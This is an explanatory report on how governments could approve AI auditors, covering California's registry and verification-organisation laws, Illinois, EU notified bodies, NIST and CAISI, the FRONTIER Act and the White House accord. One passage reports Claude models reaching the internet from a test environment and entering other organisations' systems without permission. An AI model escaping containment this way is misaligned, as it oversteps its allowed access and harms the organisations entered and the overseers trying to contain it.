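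A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The narrower 2025 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes, covered only audits that a state statute required. California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit as of August 2026, so the registry might have opened with nothing to regulate under that version. The current definition seems to include an audit that a company voluntarily commissions to check its controls against discrimination law.

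To register, an auditor must submit its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit an operating procedure that lists the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a registration number without examining the auditor's skill.

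The law's rules of conduct are more demanding than its entry requirements. An auditor may not audit a system that it helped to design or operate, or have any interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Members of the audit team may not look for a job with the client during the audit, or have held a relevant job there in the 12 months before joining the team. The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, including any specialist expertise. The auditor must keep supporting records for ten years and may not retaliate against an employee who reports it.

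Some of these rules are weaker than in earlier drafts. The 2025 bill would have made auditors wait a year after an audit before taking a job with the client, but the final law allows them to take one as soon as the audit ends.

The audit report must state its limitations, including any important evidence the auditor could not obtain. In the invented hiring audit, a firm that never saw the system's logs would have had to say so. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so applicants rejected by the hiring model would find this out only if the company told them or another law required publication.

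Accountants have to register, but a licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence and competence. It also satisfies the rules on the contents of the report, as long as the report addresses the subjects that the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This avoids subjecting accountants to two sets of rules, and the profession has experience of disciplining its members. But two firms doing the same AI audit could answer to different authorities, and an accountancy licence is not evidence that its holder can evaluate a model.

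The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors, remove them from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General. Before removing a firm, the agency must let it contest the decision or correct the problem.

### How SB 813 changed

As enacted, SB 813 goes further than registration by requiring the Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including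 misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

Nobody is required to hire an IVO under the framework, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Anthropic supported the final bill, arguing that ordinary AI audits assess internal controls, whereas IVOs would have the expertise to assess advanced models themselves and "check the homework" of their developers.

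The bill's first version to deal with AI, in March 2025, would instead have offered companies protection from lawsuits in return for certification by private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations".

| Version | Who would select the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
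| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | No special effect at first; July amendments make an audit relevant evidence |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

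The liability protection met resistance, and both consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the defence an "immunity shield" and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. Each organisation would have written its own plan for certifying developers, which the Attorney General could accept or reject but not modify. The May version reduced the defence to a presumption, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill that month after its staff warned of extra costs for the courts and the Department of Justice. The bill returned in January 2026 without the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association, then complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives".

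The June 2026 version tried to provide standards instead. Its commission, which would have included the Attorney General and members from business, academia, civil society, labour and accountancy, would have written two tiers of standards. The minimum compliance standard would have tested whether a system met California law. The advanced safety standard, applied only by IVOs, would have tested whether the system substantially exceeded the law's requirements and reflected emerging best practice. For the hiring model, the minimum might have been the 80% ratio, and the advanced tier might have added tests for disabled applicants and regular monitoring after release.

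Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the tiers. The legislature's analyses don't explain why, but they include several likely reasons. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the agency that would have housed it had opened only on 1 July. The state's Department of Technology feared that the commission's standards would conflict with work under an existing law on frontier models. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could write standards for every industry. The amended bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes 37 to 0.

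Two smaller changes in the last week may matter as much. The 24 August version defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Two days later, this became an audit of a company's internal controls, processes or systems, which is closer to what a management-system certifier already does. The earlier text also barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed. The final law rules out operational and management dependence, but lets the company pay the IVO market rates if the fee does not depend on the result.

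California therefore kept state approval of assessors but dropped the agency's duty to write standards. The agency will judge each applicant's methods without having to define a safe system. It must, however, convene working groups to identify useful standards.

### What an audit is worth in court

The dispute over liability mattered because the legal effect of passing an audit changes what companies want from an auditor. If a patient were injured after following advice from a medical chatbot that had passed its assessment, the developer could usually have defeated the claim under the March 2025 version by producing the certificate. Under the May version, the patient would have needed evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, the court can consider the audit along with everything else.

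A stronger shield would have given developers a good reason to volunteer for certification, which the final law largely does not do. But it would also have made a certificate valuable even if the system was unsafe, rewarding companies for finding the most lenient certifier. As a safeguard, the March version allowed the Attorney General to revoke an organisation's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But revocation would have come after the injury, and the injured person might still have lost the case. The enacted rule gives a careful audit some value in court and lets the other side show that an audit was superficial.

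The enacted law gives weight to an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter", but does not make clear which standards qualify. The phrase made more sense when a commission was going to publish standards. Now the agency has to "identify and consider" existing standards while it writes its criteria for IVOs, and a court may have to decide whether each of those qualifies. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, objected to this uncertainty and feared that voluntary audits would become a de facto expectation, since a plaintiff could ask why a developer had not obtained one. The law says that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, which addresses only part of that concern.

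In Illinois, a clean audit does not give a developer immunity. The Attorney General can still seek penalties if the developer has broken its own framework, and the Act leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act itself.

### European notified bodies

The EU's AI Act gives governments a firmer role in choosing assessors. Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses private firms that want to check high-risk AI systems and notifies the European Commission of those it approves. These "notified bodies" must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess, and need competent staff and procedures for protecting confidential information. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to a notification if the firm holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it doesn't. Accreditation helps a firm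 qualify, but a public authority makes the decision. American states could copy this arrangement, which uses the accreditors' technical work while keeping government responsible for the result.

Under the European system, most companies with stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Among these systems, only biometric ones can require a notified body, and the provider can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards, once those exist. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, for example, but still relies on self-assessment. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessments that product-safety law already requires.

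The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. A government can evidently set up a procedure for approving assessors well before anyone has agreed on what they should test.

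### Registration and false credit

Critics of AB 1405 fear that people will mistake registration for a sign of quality. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". The fear that people will misread registration has some basis in the final law, which requires an auditor to display its registration number on all its advertising for covered audits. The statement that registration is not a state endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website, where a potential client may never look.

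The disciplinary system also depends on complaints, and the people with the most information have little reason to complain. A client that receives a lenient report is probably satisfied. The auditor's employees may notice poor work, and the law protects them if they speak up. Outsiders usually don't have the audit report or the evidence behind it.

Supporters of the bill reply that registration is a beginning. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the same hearing that the bill was "a good first step" and compared AI audits with audited financial statements. A 2025 committee analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, acknowledges that the field is young but names firms that already audit hiring tools because of New York City's law. It also notes that nobody regulates the tests developers run on their own systems, and cites a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies in which 91% of business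 leaders thought regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. The survey is evidence of demand for audits, but not of auditors' competence.

A better reply is that AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards on competence and independence, which registered auditors must follow. The agency could therefore require an examination or accreditation later without a new law, at least for auditors who are not accountants. It would also learn from the public list who is in the market and which methods they use, which would help it write a sensible test. But the agency does not have to use this power, and if it never does, the registry will remain a directory with rules of conduct.

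The Business Software Alliance similarly objected that SB 813 lacks adequate safeguards for the competence of IVOs. This objection is less persuasive, because applicants for designation must submit evidence of their competence and the agency must judge it. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine how strict its judgement is.

### Different rules in different states

An auditor could also meet one state's rules but not another's. Illinois forbids any financial interest between the developer and the auditor, while California's registry forbids only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A trivial shareholding might therefore disqualify an auditor in Illinois but not in California.

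More variations are coming. TechNet pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face technically incompatible sets of best practices. Virginia's more cautious HB 797 provides for a study of licensing. The largest developers can afford several audits a year, but smaller companies may not be able to, and the few available auditors would have to repeat similar work for different states.

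McNerney responds that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. Fathom compares IVOs to other licensed professionals, whose credentials states often recognise across their borders, and hopes that California's designation will become a national standard in practice. Some of the enacted provisions would reduce duplication across jurisdictions. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they meet its own. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document instead, if that law or document also requires independent audits and is at least substantially equivalent.

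The states could also fill gaps in one another's rules. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but has no way to identify such auditors in advance, so a firm could offer a California designation as evidence. However, California's criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may well start before California has designated anyone.

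## A national technical agency should set the tests and approve the auditors

An auditor that qualifies in California may break the rules in Illinois, and neither state plans to test frontier models itself. Supporters of a national agency want one public body with its own technical staff to set the tests and decide who is fit to run them. In the United States, the obvious candidate is NIST, which has been the country's measurement laboratory since 1901. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models before their release.

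The case for giving this job to a national technical agency starts with measurement. The result of the hiring audit could depend on whether the auditor counts interviews or hires, and tests of frontier models involve many more such choices. A model may fail a hacking task on one attempt and succeed within a hundred, or succeed only after the tester gives it the right software tools. An audit result means little to an outsider unless somebody has fixed these choices in advance, and NIST employs people to write methods of this kind.

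Some tests also require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester must know which steps are difficult and which details are not already public. A private auditor without a security clearance may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one. The government employs people who can, and it has good reasons not to share their knowledge with every firm that wants to sell audits. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group made a related argument to NTIA, saying that involving the government in credentialing could reduce the cost and security risk of giving auditors access to AI systems.

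A publicly funded agency doesn't lose a fee when a developer dislikes its findings, and the developer can't replace it with a more lenient one. A federal rule would also cover the whole country, so an auditor would need one approval instead of several.

The agency's role determines how many of these benefits the public gets. It could write guidelines, accredit the laboratories and auditors that use them, or test models itself. Guidelines would draw on NIST's expertise in measurement, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Accreditation adds a check on the auditor's competence, but the developer still pays the auditor. Only direct testing by the agency removes that payment, and it needs by far the most staff.

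### Writing the guidelines

The most modest proposal would have NIST write voluntary guidelines. The U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a bill from Sens. John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would give NIST a year to publish technical guidelines for AI "assurance", meaning checks by the company itself or by an outsider. The guidelines would cover privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and governance. They would also recommend how often to run checks and what information and technical resources to give assessors. NIST would have to review the guidelines at least every two years and could not prescribe a particular product or solution.

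In the hiring company's case, such guidelines might specify how to count applicants whose forms look incomplete. Legislators would probably set the 80% threshold.

The bill defines an outside assessor fairly strictly. The assessor must share no ownership or employees with the company, be able to demonstrate financial independence, and have expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management. But nobody would check whether a firm meets this definition. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a committee of up to 20 people, with at least one from each of twelve groups, including AI developers, consumer advocates and labour organisations. The committee would study how other fields license or accredit their verifiers, then recommend what qualifications AI assessors should have and whether a combination of existing programmes could accredit them. If every step took the full time allowed,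 these recommendations would arrive about two years and three months after the bill became law.

MeriTalk reported that the sponsors reintroduced the bill after an earlier version had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee. The new version was still in committee in December 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

NTIA had wanted more than voluntary guidelines. Its 2024 report recommended that federal agencies work with outside groups on guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and that the government pay for more of the people and tools needed for evaluation and require independent evaluation of high-risk systems. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, gave the example of systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

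The recommendation on tools could help small audit firms in particular. NTIA noted that the largest companies and a few elite universities hold most of the computing power, and that testing a system for unlawful discrimination may require data that many organisations lack. A national agency could supply computing power and data even if it did not approve auditors.

### Accrediting the laboratories

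NIST already approves testers in other fields through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). A laboratory pays a fee and applies for accreditation to perform particular tests. NVLAP's assessors then check its staff, equipment, records and methods against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and against extra requirements for the field. They reassess the laboratory periodically, and can suspend it if it no longer meets the requirements. NVLAP does much the same job as UKAS or ANAB, but it is a government program and accredits laboratories instead of certifiers of management systems.

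Voting machines are the closest precedent for a national scheme. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, the work passes through several hands:

1. The Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency, adopts guidelines for voting systems, which NIST helps to write.
2. NVLAP assesses laboratories that want to test machines against the guidelines, and NIST's director recommends the competent ones to the commission.
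3. The commissioners vote on whether to accredit each laboratory.
4. A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the machine and reports to the commission.
5. The commission decides whether to certify the machine, and each state decides whether to require that certificate.

In October 2008, days before a presidential election, NVLAP suspended SysTest Labs over poorly documented test methods and unqualified staff. The commission then suspended the laboratory too.

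This arrangement lets NIST judge technical competence without licensing or punishing anyone. The manufacturer still hires the laboratory, however, so the problem of payment remains. The market is also small, and two laboratories have done most of the testing in recent election cycles. The arrangement relies on requirements specific enough to test, such as how accurately a machine must count ballots.

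A laboratory could probably earn NVLAP accreditation for measuring the hiring company's interview ratio. Assessors could send it a trial dataset in which some men are duplicated and some women are missing, and check whether it finds the errors. Such a trial would be much harder to design for a laboratory that tests whether a model would deceive its developer, because nobody can supply the correct answer in advance. The VET AI Act reflects this uncertainty in that it would only commission a study of whether NVLAP-accredited facilities could carry out external AI assurance.

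### Testing the models directly

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access before and after release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

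NIST announced a further programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. That should make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work. It tests frontier models, often before release, and examines the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch.

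Neither body approves auditors, and both run evaluations rather than full audits. Their experience could still help in choosing auditors. An agency that had tested a model could give the same model to a firm seeking approval and compare the firm's results with its own. The agency would learn more from this than from the firm's list of qualifications.

### How other industries divide the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied whether public or private bodies developed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it in nine fields outside AI. Eight were American: aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

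They then rated the conditions in each field as low, medium or high, using rough proxies. For example, they rated the uncertainty of the risk by the length of the relevant ISO standards and the share still under development, and the skills an auditor needed by salaries.

Public bodies tended to do more of the oversight where mistakes could badly harm outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, companies' claims were hard to check and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in markets with few companies. In aviation, the government takes part in every stage. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only those bodies. Officials could hardly test every new device, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

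Stein and colleagues derive a test for policymakers from this pattern. They first ask how critical an audit is, and then who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skill and access to do it. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information or require access to a model's internals. The government, rather than the developer, could also appoint outside specialists for these tests. Private auditors could examine companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks, while a public body accredited their expertise and penalised poor work. The hiring company's audit would go to a private auditor, because the risk is well understood and the calculation is simple.

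The study describes how governments divide the work, which may not be the best way to divide it. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes prevents harm, and they acknowledge that politics and history shaped each one. The study covers only nine cases, so a different selection could easily weaken the pattern.

They also estimated how many public staff advanced AI would need by scaling staff numbers in other fields to a $25 billion industry, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

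| Field | Public staff for audits | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

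They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff if AI remains highly critical and concentrated. In fields where the government examines complex products directly, such as medical devices and aviation, 70% to 90% of the staff are technical specialists. The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying a team of 40 by more than 30, and the AI industry has long outgrown $25 billion. Their assumption that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors is a more concrete guide. At that rate, an agency with 50 auditors could examine about four threats at once, but several developers may release models in the same month.

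The nine cases also suggest that work can move from public bodies to private auditors over time. In aviation, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and other fields, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government could do the same with AI, testing the most dangerous capabilities itself until it understands them well enough to hand the tests over to private auditors.

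### Washington's plans

The Trump administration has chosen to test models directly, but only those that developers volunteer. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. NIST's director has only a consulting role. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of models and does not mention outside auditors.

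*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the tests in August, but that a White House official would not immediately give details of the metrics or how agencies would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may keep developers from training their models to pass a test, but it also prevents private auditors from using the test and outside experts from finding its mistakes.

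The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on developers for money. But they have long worked with the agencies whose tests they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

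The fullest plan for approving auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill led by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A June draft would have had CAISI's director license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). The July bill gives that power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

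The bill has two levels of audit. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. That organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were adequate, which the yearly audit would not.

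To get a licence, an organisation would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary, who could consult expert panels, would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The licensed verifier would then report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate the findings first. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether the findings were reproducible.

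A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Verifiers would therefore answer mainly to the Under Secretary, and the system would depend heavily on that official's diligence.

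The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the June draft, compares verification to an independent crash test in which the government, not the company, decides how much risk is acceptable. The July bill only partly fits that description, because the government would set minimum requirements but each verifier would propose its own tests. Mitigation would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they did.

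The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes the competition this would create and expects it to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from safety institutes. Many of those engineers may still own shares in their old employers, so conflict-of-interest rules would determine how many could take part.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk, which would override the Illinois mandate. California's registry might survive because its rules bind auditors, not developers. The ban would take effect on enactment, but the largest developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, states would lose this power in return for yearly audits by unlicensed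 firms. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July.

The Senate has made less progress. On 29 September, Sen. Mark Warner asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill on mandatory safety reviews, by unanimous consent. Sen. Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

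A Senate bill analysed by the law firm King & Spalding would make reviews compulsory without relying on private auditors. A board based at NIST would write the technical evaluations and periodically reassess them, and developers would have to give the government access to their models. The NSA's director would then share guidance on any security threats, but developers could decide whether to act on it. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have instead proposed that the Department of Energy run mandatory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has classified information and secure buildings because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

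In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for AI models, including its own, based on how aviation is regulated. The comparison suggests a strong agency, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before passengers can fly in it. But the FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, and investigators criticised that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. An AI agency that copied aviation would still have to decide whose checks to accept, including whether to rely on the developer's employees, who know the model best.

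### Speed, money and politics

Government testing can be slow. In NIST's programme for cryptographic products, NVLAP-accredited laboratories do the testing, but NIST and its Canadian partner review each laboratory's results before issuing a certificate. In recent years that review has often taken more than a year, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its model several times. Supporters can reply that the delay comes from reviewing every product. An agency that approved verifiers once and let them report directly, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would avoid most of it. The Act would also let the Under Secretary revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, but that power would not help if the agency was slow to issue licences.

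The agency's funding is less certain than its duties. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves the resources for developing the tests unclear. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026), though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum, and the fees it would charge developers would cover only the cost of registering them. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees. If every developer paid into a common fund, no single company could threaten to withhold an assessor's fee. This mixture would therefore keep the main advantage of public funding without relying entirely on Congress.

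Political pressure is a more serious objection, because a public agency answers to a minister or a president. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Sen. Warner's office (2026) complained that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow finding about a way around the models' safeguards. The order may have been justified, but outsiders could not tell. The same department would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, and an official could use that power to favour a lenient verifier or obstruct a developer the government dislikes.

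Priorities can change quickly too. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a safety accord with AI executives on the 29th, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. CAISI also has no firm basis in law. A commerce secretary created it, and the June draft would have written it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

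Legislation can limit this kind of interference. The FRONTIER Act lists the findings that the Under Secretary must make before granting or revoking a licence. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry, but not on their independence from the government. The voting-machine system goes further. Leaders of both parties recommend candidates for the Election Assistance Commission's four seats, and the commission needs three votes to act. This makes it hard for one party to control accreditation, but it also makes accreditation easy to stop. For about four years from late 2010, the commission had too few members to act.

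Some people worry that helping to approve auditors would damage NIST. It is not a regulator, and companies have let its staff see unreleased models partly because those staff cannot fine them. The Congressional Research Service notes that even voluntary federal reviews may expose developers to more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Companies would probably answer more cautiously if the person asking could also revoke their auditor's licence.

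The voting-machine system offers a way round this, since NIST assesses the laboratories and a separate commission accredits them. Congress could do the same for AI auditors, with NIST assessing their competence and another body granting licences and handling penalties. CAISI could then continue its voluntary tests, although developers would want to know whether it shared their answers with the licensing body.

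## Companies should choose their own auditors while standards mature

Whoever licenses AI auditors, at NIST or elsewhere, has to know what a good audit looks like. Some people doubt that anyone knows this yet and would let companies choose their own auditors until the methods mature. The Trump administration takes this approach to frontier developers, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations have made similar arguments against California's auditor bills. Since the argument is about timing, its supporters can accept certification later. Even the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

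### Why it might be too early

At a California Senate committee hearing in July 2025, the Chamber's Laura Bennett called AB 1405, the auditor registry bill, "premature", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. She argued that AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. Opponents wanted legislators to develop both before opening a registry.

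Early rules could also stay in force after the methods behind them are out of date. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A state that wrote an examination for auditors in 2024 might well have focused on harmful chatbot answers and not asked whether a test environment could contain the model. Auditors who had passed would then have had a reason to defend the old examination, because a new one would make their credential worth less.

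This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute. It is weaker against rules of conduct, since a ban on auditing a system you helped design will not go out of date when the next model appears. Legislators can also leave the technical requirements to an agency, as California did.

The Chamber's call for standards first would be more persuasive if it had supported a way to write them. It also opposed SB 813 and doubted that the bill's proposed commission could write standards for every industry. The Chamber may prefer that companies write the standards themselves.

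Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The discussions grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in which he proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

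But FINRA has powers that such a body would lack. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, has to approve most of its rules. If AI developers could leave their organisation whenever they disliked a finding, it would have trouble disciplining them.

### The White House accord

The administration's own plan is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six executives on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part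 of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits" but at first gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Clayton chairs, and agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised in September | Date added in December |
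|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
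| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The fourth promise is looser than the others. The companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

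Nobody can compel the companies to meet these dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding but said the December meeting "adds heft" to it. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a signer that ignored its promise might face a complaint, but the promise is worded loosely enough to be kept in many ways. The dates do make one promise easy to check, since from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

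Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expects commercial pressure to enforce it. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This pressure is real, because a company that sells to banks and hospitals cannot have many public disasters without losing business. But it works best on failures that customers can see and trace to one developer, and a company under competitive pressure may take a risk whose consequences would appear only years later.

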